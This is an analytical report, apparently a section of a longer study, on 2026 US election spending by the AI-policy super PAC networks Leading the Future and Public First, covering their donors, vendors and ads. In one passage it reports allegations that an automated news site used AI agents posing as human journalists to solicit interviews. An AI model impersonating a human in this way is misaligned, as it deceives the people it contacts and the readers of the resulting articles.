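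The network's April total is another sign that the January figure included pledges. The network announced that month that it had raised more than $140 million to date, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The lead committee had just reported $25 million in new gifts, so if the earlier $125 million had all been money already received, the new total should have been at least $150 million. "More than $140 million" could describe $150 million, but political groups do not usually understate their fundraising.

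The lead committee's filings show that it did not spend enough in 2025 to have given the nonprofit Build American AI the $5 million that NOTUS reported. The committee took in $50.3 million that year and ended it with $39.3 million, so it spent $11 million, including $5 million each to the super PACs Think Big and American Mission. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 lists no payment to Build American AI either. Until then, at least, the nonprofit was probably funded by donors whom no filing names.

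By spring a second figure of $125 million was in circulation, but it counted $50 million twice. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint attributed "over $125 million" to a handful of investors, listing $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz, $50 million from their firm, $25 million from the Brockmans and $100,000 from Perplexity. The firm's $50 million is the same money as the founders' two gifts. Guardrails Alliance (2026), a super PAC that favors strict AI rules, appears to have made the same error. Its total of $125.5 million equals the $75.5 million recorded in Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) plus $50 million. These totals resemble the network's own January figure by coincidence, which probably made the error harder to notice.

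Transformer's figure of $75.5 million for the lead committee is slightly higher than the $75.1 million that donors gave it. At least half of the difference is bank interest, of which the committee earned $225,222 in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Citation Needed's combined total of $80.8 million counts a $5 million transfer to Think Big twice, because the money is already in the lead committee's total. Counting it once gives about $75.9 million, which is the best figure for disclosed outside gifts to the network's federal super PACs.

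Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) later reported an even larger figure of more than $180 million in giving by AI companies, executives and investors. That total covers both sides of the dispute, including Anthropic, and counts gifts to nonprofits as well as super PACs, so it does not measure the size of Leading the Future.

New donations nearly stopped after February. The lead committee began the second quarter with $51.1 million, transferred out $20 million and finished with $31.5 million, so it cannot have received another large donation that quarter. The network announced $100 million in planned funding at its launch and has disclosed raising three-quarters of that, almost all from two groups of donors that committed in the first month. This bears on the claim that "the AI industry" financed the campaign against state AI laws, because Google, Microsoft,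 Nvidia and OpenAI are not among the disclosed donors. They may have given to Build American AI, but the filings contain no evidence of that.

### What the network spent

Sledge's analysis of FEC records for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), found that the network had spent $27.4 million on primaries by 26 October. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing the same analysis, adds that the network had spent another $7.4 million on the general election and reported $34 million in cash. Both spending totals are independent expenditures.

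The total had reached $37.6 million by early December, according to Citation Needed. The extra $2.8 million came in the last days of the general election or in late reports covering those days. It brings general election spending to roughly $10 million, matching the figure that Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) cites from WIRED. Think Big accounted for $18.7 million of the total, American Mission for $16.3 million and Building the Future for $2.5 million.

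Half of the money, $18.8 million, supported Republicans, and $10.6 million supported Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million opposed Alex Bores, a Democrat and the only candidate the network spent against. If its leaders wanted to frighten legislators, they relied on his example alone. The network spread its support widely, which would make sense if its leaders wanted friends in Congress. Apart from Bores and the Senate candidate in South Carolina, 48 candidates received support worth about $500,000 each on average. That much can matter in a quiet primary, but in a safe seat its main effect is probably goodwill. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the direct spending by AI super PACs, on both sides, went to contested general election races.

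Independent expenditures understate what the campaign cost. Think Big had paid out $23.1 million by 14 October, but its independent expenditures still totaled only $18.8 million in December, so at least $4.3 million went to other things. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint, which covers the months to April, lists $1.7 million in operating expenditures for Think Big, whose payments included polling, research and several kinds of consulting. The federal totals also exclude spending on state races, including the $3 million for Florida.

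WIRED reported that the network ended the cycle with just over $20 million. If all of that belongs to the super PACs, about $18 million of the $75.9 million in disclosed gifts was neither spent on independent expenditures nor left in the bank. Transfers to state committees, consultants and overhead could account for much of that $18 million.

The leftover $20 million may matter more to legislators than anything in the 2026 totals. It is more than twice what the network spent against Bores, and a House member considering an AI safety bill in January 2027 will face voters again in less than two years. The threat of similar spending weakens if the donors lose interest, as Brockman's remark suggests he had.

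### The payments through two Delaware companies

The filings show how much the network spent to support or oppose each candidate, and when, but not which firms made the advertisements. On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to investigate, alleging that Think Big and American Mission were using shell companies to hide the real recipients of their money.

Think Big had reported spending $6.7 million by then and had paid 96.8 percent of it to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had spent $4.4 million, about 94 percent of it with Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025, gave mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and had no website. Lantern had no other known client, and Summit Ridge's only other client was American Mission Florida. Yet the two companies reportedly supplied television, digital and print advertising,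 text messages, polling, research and consulting. American Mission's payments to Summit Ridge even covered banking fees.

By late October the network had routed more than $30 million this way, according to Bot Mutiny's account of The Intercept's analysis. That is most of what it had spent on races.

Federal law requires a political committee to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year and to give the date, amount and purpose, but there is an exception for subcontractors. In 1983 the FEC advised Walter Mondale's campaign that it need not list payments its media firm made to others while doing its job. The commission relied on three facts: the firm was separate from the campaign, they had negotiated at arm's length, and the firm expected to have other clients. According to the complaint, Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these conditions.

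The Campaign Legal Center has some good precedents. The FEC acted against a Louisiana Senate campaign that had paid a phone-bank company through its media firm because the candidate wanted to hide the company's links to the white supremacist David Duke. It also acted against Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign, which had used a vendor to pass money to an Iowa state senator. In both cases the vendor only passed on the money and had no part in the work.

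The complaint's weak point is that nobody outside the network knows whether Lantern and Summit Ridge are mere conduits for payments to other vendors. In 2022 three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against another committee, partly because they thought a committee must name subcontractors only when its vendor is a mere conduit. If Lantern's staff hire the advertising firms and supervise their work, Think Big could argue that it has met this narrower standard. The Campaign Legal Center considers the commissioners' reading wrong and has challenged the dismissal in court. The companies' shared formation date, mail-center addresses and lack of websites are strong circumstantial evidence that the network created both, but they don't establish what the law required it to report.

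The motive may be fairly ordinary. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that the real vendors wanted to avoid publicity for working against AI regulation. It adds that American political consultants usually serve one party, and politicians may punish a firm that helps the other. A network that pays for both Democratic and Republican campaigns would often face this problem.

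Even so, the secrecy makes illegal coordination harder to detect. A super PAC and a candidate who use the same consultant can coordinate through that person. Reporters and rival campaigns normally look for such overlaps by comparing the vendors in each side's filings. Here the trail stops at Lantern or Summit Ridge, so the filings are nearly useless for this purpose. There is no evidence that the network coordinated illegally with anybody.

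Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment in October, when the accusation was still unproven. The FEC lacked a quorum when it received the complaint, so its silence is not evidence for or against the complaint.

### Other industry money on the same side

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, backs Innovation Council Action. Axios reported in April that the group planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. The group is a 501(c)(4), so the public may never learn who funded it.

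Its existence also suggests that the people who wanted light regulation did not entirely trust each other. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint cites an NBC News report from October 2025 that Leading the Future had irked the White House. Leading the Future supports candidates of both parties, while a scorecard based on the president's agenda would presumably favor Republicans. Leading the Future could therefore support a Democrat who wanted a national AI law with weak safeguards, while the other group opposed the same candidate.

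Meta, which develops its own AI models, funded separate groups that focus on state politics. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), a tracker that combines federal and state filings, found that two Meta-linked groups had spent $1.6 million by early March, compared with $11.3 million for Leading the Future. Most primaries had not yet taken place, so these figures are a poor guide to the final totals. State spending like this affects federal bills only indirectly. If a state legislature never passes a frontier AI law, Congress has one less law to preempt, and developers are under less pressure to accept a federal standard.

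## What filings and company statements show about Public First and Anthropic

Public First's super PACs had raised about $29.7 million from outside the network by the end of September 2026. About $24.3 million of that came through the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't name its donors. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million on terms that forbid using the money for elections. If the nonprofit kept to those terms, the public does not know who paid for most of the network's campaign.

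### How Carson and Stewart built the network

Brad Carson and Chris Stewart presented their project as an answer to Leading the Future. In their founding press release, quoted in Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, they promised to defend the public "against those who aim to buy their way out of sensible AI regulation". The network's bipartisan super PAC, Public First, collects money from named donors and passes it on, mostly to the Democratic arm. It buys no election advertising.

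The network aimed to raise $75 million for the midterms and had nearly $50 million by late February. According to Axios, it announced on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Alex Bores lost his New York primary during those ten days, and the organizers attributed the $20 million to a backlash against the industry's spending. As with Leading the Future's announcements, nobody can check the $80 million against FEC reports, and it may include pledges.

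The super PACs' own figures are easier to check. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) and Transformer's page on the third committee give these totals:

| Super PAC | Raised by 30 September | From the nonprofit | From the Public First super PAC | Independent expenditures by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $20.7 million | $15.4 million | $4.0 million | $18.5 million |
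| Defending Our Values PAC | $8.4 million | $7.9 million | $0.3 million | $7.9 million |
| Public First | $4.9 million | $1.0 million | – | None |

The three committees took in $29.7 million, excluding transfers between them. Their receipts add up to $34.1 million because that sum counts the transfers twice. Citation Needed gives a total of $12.9 million, which can't be complete because the site also reports that the Democratic arm raised $2.9 million and spent $16 million.

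By 26 October the network had spent $23.3 million of the $50.7 million that Sledge counted for both sides in the primaries, and another $1.1 million on the general election. The December figures in the table total $26.4 million, which is $2.0 million more. Nearly all of that difference comes from Transformer's higher figure for spending in support of Bores, which is $15.0 million compared with Citation Needed's $13.2 million. Because his primary was in June, the network seems to have spent almost nothing in the last week before the general election.

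These totals exclude $3.5 million that the network reportedly spent in the autumn to support Scott Wiener, a House candidate in San Francisco. The nonprofit may have paid for that directly. The FEC's *Public First Action Inc* lists the nonprofit as a filer of "electioneering communications", which are broadcast ads that name a candidate shortly before an election without urging a vote.

Carson told CNBC in July that the group would spend in 50 to 60 races. Its super PACs supported or opposed 16 federal candidates, and more than half of their money went to Bores. This count may omit some state races, but the network still fell far short of its plan.

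The three super PACs had only about $2.1 million in the bank at the end of June, when Leading the Future had $31.5 million. That understates their resources, since the nonprofit Public First had given Jobs and Democracy PAC nearly $10 million that quarter, according to Axios, and could presumably give more. But members of Congress can look up Leading the Future's reserves and not Public First's, so they can't check whether Public First has the money to keep Carson's promise that no official who backs safeguards will stand alone.

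### What Anthropic gave, and on what terms

According to Built In, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in September 2025 that the company was "actively working" on a super PAC strategy. Anthropic had not yet given anything to Public First.

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million for Public First Action on 12 February. It said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, and that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing safeguards. It also cited a recent poll in which 69 percent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Anthropic warned that powerful systems could act outside their users' control, but it did not list loss of control among its priorities for Public First Action, although transparency rules could cover it.

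The announcement of Anthropic's $20 million donation described public education but mentioned no restriction on the money. Reporters assumed the money would help candidates. Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, wrote that the gift would strengthen the fight against Leading the Future. About two months later, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had barred the use of its donation to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. By then, Public First's super PACs had spent heavily in several primaries, and many people believed Anthropic was paying for it.

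On 21 July the company gave another $20 million. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) confirmed the amount and that it was in addition to the February gift. According to Anthropic, neither donation may be used to influence any federal, state or local election. The spokesperson's wording in April covered only federal elections. The broader restriction matters because Public First had also planned to support candidates in state races.

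The restriction does not apply to Anthropic's employees. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC on 4 May. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) notes that the super PAC could use the money for or against candidates. The super PAC's second-quarter report shows that it began April with $446,000 and received no other sizable gift before 8 June. By 3 June it had sent $1.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, so at least $850,000 of that must have been Amodei's. Most of Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending supported Bores.

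Four other Anthropic employees gave the super PAC a combined $2.15 million between 8 and 11 June. On 12 June, eleven days before the New York primary, the super PAC sent another $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Altogether, Amodei and other Anthropic staff gave the network's super PACs about $3.4 million.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears among the donors to the super PACs Leading the Future and Public First, though a senior executive at each company gave personally. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave 25 times as much as Amodei of Anthropic. On this evidence, "Anthropic's super PAC" is no better a name for Public First than "OpenAI's super PAC" is for Leading the Future. But Anthropic also gave company money to an affiliated nonprofit, and no public record shows OpenAI doing the same.

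Anthropic's employees also fund AnthroPAC, an ordinary PAC, which can give directly to candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that it registered on 3 April. Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026) shows that the PAC raised about $404,000 and gave $198,250 to about 80 candidates of both parties, nearly all of them sitting members of Congress.

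Richard Blumenthal and Jay Obernolte, who sponsored very different AI bills, each got $3,500, as did Maria Cantwell, who opposes preemption if the federal standard is weak. These sums are too small to decide a race, and a company that wanted one particular bill would be unlikely to divide its gifts this way. The pattern looks like ordinary corporate giving to stay on good terms with whoever ends up writing the law.

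### How restricted money can still help a campaign

Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million in unrestricted funds and plans to spend $20 million on public education and $10 million on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can pay for its education work with the gift and send its original $30 million to super PACs. That would triple its election spending, although none of the company's money would go to a campaign.

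The gift would matter less if the nonprofit had planned to spend only $5 million on education and $25 million on elections. The gift would then free just $5 million for elections, and the other $15 million would have to pay for additional education. In both cases the nonprofit could spend more on elections because of the gift, but no more than $30 million, which is all the unrestricted money it has.

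Gifts restricted to education can also allow a 501(c)(4) to spend more on elections. Tax law bars such a group from making election work its main activity, which lawyers commonly take to mean that election work must stay below half of its spending. A group that sent $24.3 million to super PACs would therefore want to spend at least that much on other things, and $40 million for education would more than cover that amount.

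Citation Needed's list shows that the nonprofit moved $5.5 million to the super PACs between 17 and 24 February, within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement. That timing would fit with Anthropic's gift having freed other money, but the network was also advertising in Texas and North Carolina before their 3 March primaries, so it had a good reason to move money then anyway. If the network's nearly $50 million in February included Anthropic's $20 million, it still had close to $30 million from other donors, more than enough to cover the transfers.

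The second gift probably did little for the 2026 candidates. Four days before it, the nonprofit announced a $15 million effort to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic's gift could have paid for that effort and freed $15 million of the nonprofit's other money for elections. But the three super PACs had only $1.8 million left at the end of September and spent little on the general election. If the nonprofit saved the money, it could spend it in 2028.

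### Who paid for the super PACs

About $4.3 million of the $29.7 million came from donors named in the filings. Anthropic staff gave most of that. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000 and told Transformer he wanted to counter the AI industry's political spending. Kate Woolverton, an engineer at Google DeepMind, gave $250,000, and Todor Markov, who works at Meta, gave $50,000 to each party arm. The tracker's donor lists don't account for about $1 million.

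The remaining $24.3 million came from the nonprofit. In April, when the nonprofit had given $5.5 million, Transformer reasoned that all of it must have come from donors other than Anthropic, since Anthropic's money could not go to elections. The same reasoning applies to the larger amount. Public First Action declined to identify these donors. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had contributed to the group, but gave no names or amounts.

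Many of the unnamed donors may also work at Anthropic. If so, their wealth would depend partly on the company's shares, and the campaign would be closer to Anthropic than the restriction suggests. No filing confirms this or rules it out. Citation Needed describes the network as funded "chiefly" by Anthropic. That is an exaggeration by the network's own account, since the company's $40 million would be at most 40 percent of the more than $100 million raised by late July.

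#### The two networks' disclosures

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Outside money in the federal super PACs | About $75.9 million | About $29.7 million by 30 September |
| Share from donors the filings name | Nearly all | About 15 percent |
| Money from a nonprofit with unnamed donors | None in the filings | About $24.3 million |
| Donors to the nonprofit | Unnamed | Unnamed, except that Anthropic announced its own gifts |

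Voters can learn much more about who paid for an advertisement from Leading the Future than from Public First, where unnamed donors supplied most of the money. Leading the Future's disclosure has small gaps. The donors of Building the Future are missing, and Transformer found that Perplexity, a government contractor and so barred from election spending, had given its $100,000 through a separate company.

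Voters who want to know who made an advertisement have more reason to complain about Leading the Future than about Public First. The Campaign Legal Center's accusation about shell companies was against Leading the Future's super PACs, not Public First's. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the accused super PACs denied wrongdoing, and it also mentioned criticism of Public First over its donors.

Both practices make it harder to see who is trying to influence an election, but secrecy about donors is worse because voters can tell from a donor's identity whose interests an advertisement serves. The identity of an advertising firm matters mainly for detecting coordination. Donor secrecy is also awkward for Public First, which lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue and whose network asks AI companies to let outsiders check their claims. One can fairly reply that a dangerous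 model could do far more harm than an anonymous donor, but the network's own claims about its funding are still very hard to check.

### Other committees on the safety side

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded by Democratic organizers, launched in June with money from tech workers, labor unions and parents. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) put its funds at $5 million, but the PAC reported less than $400,000 in cash at the end of June. It may have spent some of the $5 million by then, or the figure may have included pledges. Unlike Public First, it also campaigns for workers' rights and against the political influence of AI billionaires.

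Chris Larsen, a billionaire cryptocurrency investor, started You Can Push Back, which spent $3.3 million supporting Bores, according to NPR. His involvement means the race was not only a fight between two AI companies, although he was still a technology investor trying to decide a House race. DREAM NYC, another super PAC in that race, was so close to the Bores campaign that a government accountability group raised concerns about illegal coordination, Transformer reported.

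These groups were much smaller than Public First, and they did not share its promise to protect supporters of AI safeguards in both parties.

### Does Anthropic want rules that favor Anthropic?

Critics quoted by Citation Needed suspect that Anthropic is simply pushing policies that would help its business. The technology critic Molly White told NPR that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The two companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and both were planning to go public. Anthropic also spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, while OpenAI spent $1.02 million.

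The critics have a plausible case. A rich developer can afford audits and reports more easily than a poor one, and a law requiring precautions Anthropic already takes would cost its rivals more than it would cost Anthropic. Anthropic also wants tighter limits on chip exports and on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and these limits would hold back its Chinese competitors.

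Anthropic replied in February that good rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that they should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. This answers the worry about small companies fairly well. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, audits would begin only with developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and a company with that much money can pay an auditor. The reply is weaker on export controls. Anthropic defends them on national security grounds, and it may be right, but they would still help its business.

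By July, Anthropic was calling transparency insufficient. It wanted developers to test dangerous models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and keep their systems secure. It also wanted governments to be able to impose civil penalties and ultimately to slow or block a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. Anthropic called its proposal the strongest from any frontier lab or policymaker, which is debatable because the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would also make developers hand over their model weights on request.

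The power to block a model could be very expensive for Anthropic. If a developer expected a new model to earn $10 million a day, a first suspension under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days and cost it $450 million in sales. Competitors could also catch up in the meantime. The company with the most capable model would run the greatest risk, because it would probably reach a dangerous capability first. Anthropic was in that position in April, when it limited the release of Mythos.

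A law would take away Anthropic's freedom to reverse its own decision when a competitor catches up. That would be a real loss for Anthropic, even though a critic might say that the law would mainly burden others because the company had already accepted this burden voluntarily.

Anthropic's motive is hard to infer from these positions, because a developer that feared its own technology would support many of the same rules as one that wanted to burden its rivals. The blocking power is the best evidence of sincerity, since it could hurt Anthropic more than anyone else, while the export controls best fit the critics' account. Anthropic's position on preemption is weaker evidence of motive, because state laws also bind its American competitors and the company would accept a federal replacement with strong enough safeguards.

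## What the advertisements said and left out

Outside New York's 12th district, most of the candidate advertisements that the two networks bought were about subjects such as President Trump, drug companies and the cost of living, and did not mention AI. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, ran advertisements on AI policy, mainly about China, jobs and state laws. Neither network said much to the public about loss of control over AI or the testing of models.

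### Candidate advertisements

Leading the Future released its first two candidate ads in December 2025. One attacked Alex Bores for wanting states to regulate AI. The other supported Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer running for an open House seat in Texas. The Gober ad's closest reference to AI was a phrase about "promoting American technology investment", as Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. Before the March primary, an American Mission ad called Gober a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight". The Texas Tribune put the cost of airing that ad at about $372,000.

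In Utah, the same network's Democratic arm recommended Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, pointed out that Leading the Future's money paid for both ads. Both descriptions of the candidates may well have been accurate, but voters could not tell from the ads why the sponsor was spending the money.

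Public First did the same thing in Texas, where its Republican arm ran a pro-Trump ad for Carlos De La Cruz while its Democratic arm ran an anti-Trump ad for Colin Allred. In Oregon, Leading the Future supported the Democrat Val Hoyle with a line that almost any Democratic group could have written. It praised her for "standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs", according to a Los Angeles Times story carried in News Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

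The candidates often had more to say about AI than their sponsors did:

| Candidate | Network | What the ad stressed | The candidate's record or position on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober, Texas Republican | Leading the Future | Loyalty to Trump | Promised policies to win "the global technology race" |
| Jessica Steinmann, Texas Republican | Leading the Future | Law enforcement, affordability and "American innovation" | Wanted fewer regulations so that the US would dominate China in AI |
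| Carlos De La Cruz, Texas Republican | Public First | Support for Trump | Wanted stronger chip export controls and better security at AI labs |
| Colin Allred, Texas Democrat | Public First | Opposition to Trump | Wanted a federal framework that left state laws in place |
| Celeste Maloy, Utah Republican | Public First | Trump's praise for her | Had "worked the issue" of AI regulation, according to Public First |

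Maloy's primary is the clearest case of an ad whose message differed from the reason for funding it. Public First spent more than $950,000 on the race because of her work on AI, and in November she and two other House members published an outline for an AI safety bill. The ad quoted Trump saying she would "never let you down".

Public First was more willing to mention AI when a politician was already known for working on it. Its first ad in Tennessee promoted two of Republican senator Marsha Blackburn's bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). The second bill would write into law the call for a national AI framework in Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Promoting it was slightly odd for a network that defends state laws, but it fits Public First's position that preemption is acceptable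 if the federal rules are strong. Child safety was also the least contentious AI topic, since the two networks agreed on it.

### How many ads mentioned AI

Koltai's review, probably the broadest, covered more than 300 online video ad campaigns for or against candidates, with examples from Google's public archive of political ads. It found that the ads often did not mention AI. Looking at smaller sets of ads, the Los Angeles Times found that both networks had "largely shied away" from the subject by June, and The Texas Tribune found the same of most of the ads in Texas.

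An exact percentage would be hard to establish. The Tech Oversight Project warns in *AI Super PACs* (2026), its online library of ads from ten industry-funded groups, that it cannot catalog all the digital ads. A group can show a digital ad to a few thousand people in one district for a week, and a researcher elsewhere may never see it.

How prominent AI was in the advertising also depends on whether one counts ads or dollars. By Sledge's figures, the networks spent $21.3 million, or 42 percent of their primary spending, on the race involving Bores, where both sides ran ads about AI. AI could therefore have featured in a sizable minority of the spending even if voters in Texas or Utah saw almost no ads that mentioned it.

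### Why the networks talked about other things

Suppose a group wants a House member who will vote to override state AI laws. Its polling shows that Trump's endorsement would win over one in ten undecided primary voters, while the candidate's view of AI would win over almost none. The group will buy an ad about Trump, because the member's later vote on AI is equally useful to it whichever ad helped elect the member. In May 2026, a Washington Post article on why a tech industry super PAC was running ads about ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, included the explanation "It's called winning" in its headline.

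The networks also chose ordinary topics. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found that 55 percent of broadcast ad airings in House and Senate races mentioned Trump, including over 70 percent of airings for Republican candidates.

Leading the Future also had reason to stay silent because many voters distrusted AI and did not want data centers near them. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that wants less corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". A candidate would gain little from an ad presenting them as the AI industry's choice.

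Leading the Future's cause was unpopular, but that reason does not explain the silence of Public First, whose call for safeguards was popular. The most likely explanation is that voters agreed with Public First about AI but didn't choose candidates on that basis. If so, the two networks ran similar ads for different reasons.

Spending $500,000 on ads that never mention AI can still send politicians a message about AI that voters miss, because politicians know who is paying. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center, which studies money in politics, told The Texas Tribune that candidates typically notice who spends on their behalf. He added that policymakers "may be afraid of making them angry".

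A win in such a race is almost no evidence of what voters think of AI rules. American Mission presented Gober as a Trump loyalist, and primary voters might have chosen him just as readily if he had favored strict audits. The winner also hasn't promised voters anything on AI, so the ads don't commit him to voting either way.

Even the sponsor's identity can be a poor guide to a candidate's position. Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican whom Public First supported, told The Texas Tribune that she favored uniform national regulations with safeguards and wanted to help turn Trump's AI framework into law. That framework urges Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens", so her victory can't be counted as a vote for state AI laws.

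Voters did hear about AI from other advertisers. An NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million between January and early September on ads mentioning data centers. That is nearly as much as the two networks spent on all their primaries. But opposition to a data center is usually about electricity, water and land, and campaigning against one does not commit a politician to a position on whether anyone should test the AI models it runs.

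### Build American AI's campaign for a national standard

Build American AI could talk about AI directly because it was trying to influence policy rather than win a particular race. In November 2025 it launched a $10 million television, digital and social media ad campaign for a uniform national policy. Newsio (2025), citing a memo about the campaign, reported that the group also planned 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in one week. The calls would have reached Congress while House leaders were considering adding preemption to the defense bill.

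The group's director, Nathan Leamer, said there was "broad public demand" for congressional action and a uniform approach. The group later cited more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters as evidence. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found, using Google and Meta data, that by early March the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads asking people to sign up. The ads, which cost about a dollar for each supporter the group claimed, had 10 to 12 million views and asked people to help the industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home".

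The names seem mostly to belong to real people, but it is less clear what those people support. One of the ads said that "Congress must act now", and a person who wanted very strict federal rules could have signed up after seeing it. But the letter the group drafted for supporters to send to legislators asked them to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Transformer found that neither Build American AI nor its affiliates had explained in detail what the national standard should require. The group's representatives did not address Transformer's questions. Brad Carson called the list "vaporware", though he had an obvious interest in dismissing a rival's supporters.

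By the end of August, the group had turned to data centers and planned to spend millions of dollars in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). It argued that the country should build the infrastructure to lead in AI while protecting families and the environment, and praised the Texas governor's policy of making companies pay for the power infrastructure they need. This message was more defensive than "beat China", and in it the group conceded that critics had a point about costs.

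Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, had about $50 million in cash at that time, well above what Leading the Future's main super PAC had held at the end of June. This was the network's largest known reserve. The super PAC had given the nonprofit only $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to FEC data that Transformer cited.

### Paid influencers, fake critics and an automated news site

In May 2026, WIRED reported that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the campaign encouraged them to discuss the risks of China's progress to American jobs, data privacy and national security. Nobody outside the group knows who funded the posts.

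An influencer may sincerely believe that Chinese AI is dangerous and still accept money to say so. But viewers will probably give more weight to a favorite creator's own opinion than to a paid message, and they may not be able to tell which one they are watching.

The evidence about fake accounts is stronger because the group partly acknowledged them. The Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, reported in June that it had connected a series of fake accounts to Build American AI. One of them, "JonathanDoomer", posed as a critic of AI and shared pro-China and anti-innovation posts, along with memes promoting violence to stop the spread of AI. Politico later described the account as a "strawman" for what Leading the Future thought its opponents believed.

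Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy, which is not a denial that it ran them. Their purpose can only be inferred, but it is hard to think of an innocent one. Accounts like these could lead a legislator's staff to associate people who want incident reports and audits with people who want violence, though it is unclear whether they fooled anyone influential.

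The evidence is weaker for the third case, an automated news site called The Wire by Acutus. In April the online publication Model Republic linked the site to Leading the Future and alleged that the site's interview requests came from AI agents posing as human journalists. Tom's Hardware counted nearly 100 articles with real quotations gathered by the fake reporters. The articles closely matched Leading the Future's policy goals and targeted researchers and advocates skeptical of rapid AI development. That resemblance alone does not prove that the network paid for or directed the site, since anyone who favored light regulation might publish similar articles.

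### Public First's issue advertising, and the missing argument about control

Public First Action's closest equivalent to the $10 million campaign was a $15 million project for conservatives that it announced in July. It began with more than $7 million in advertising and featured four Republicans who had supported AI safeguards: Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, and Representative Byron Donalds, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Such issue advertising is hard to separate from election advertising. Leading the Future was also backing Donalds, in the Florida governor's race, so both networks were promoting him as an ally.

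Public First also tends to mislead. It presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech", although Anthropic, its best-known backer, was then worth $380 billion, as Transformer noted.

This advertising came closest to the subject of model testing by featuring Hawley, who has a bill on it with Blumenthal. But an ad can praise Hawley for standing up to technology companies without mentioning that bill. The word "safeguards" is also ambiguous, since it can mean child safety, chip export limits or outside audits. Of the industry side's known material, the fake critic's dealt most directly with fear of dangerous AI, apparently to make that fear look ridiculous.

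The argument about China is indirectly relevant to safety bills, because if rules slow American developers down, a Chinese company might reach a dangerous capability first. But applying this argument to the FRONTIER Act requires showing that reporting a loss of control within 72 hours, or letting an auditor look at internal use, would delay developers enough to matter. Build American AI told people in its ads to beat China, but didn't try to show this.

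Few political ads explain any bill in detail, and the networks did not build public demand for or against the provisions on control and testing. Any influence the money had on those provisions would therefore have had to come through the legislators themselves.

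## The campaign over Alex Bores in New York's 12th district

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district was the most expensive contest between the two networks. The district crosses Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person in the country. Its longtime representative, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. Because Democrats win the seat easily, the primary on 23 June 2026 would in effect choose Nadler's successor.

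Alex Bores, a 35-year-old state assemblyman from the Upper East Side, promised to regulate AI in Congress as he had in New York. His main rival became Micah Lasher, an assemblyman from the Upper West Side who had worked for Governor Kathy Hochul. Two other candidates began the race better known than either: Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy with a large following on social media, and George Conway, a lawyer famous for attacking President Trump.

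### What the RAISE Act required

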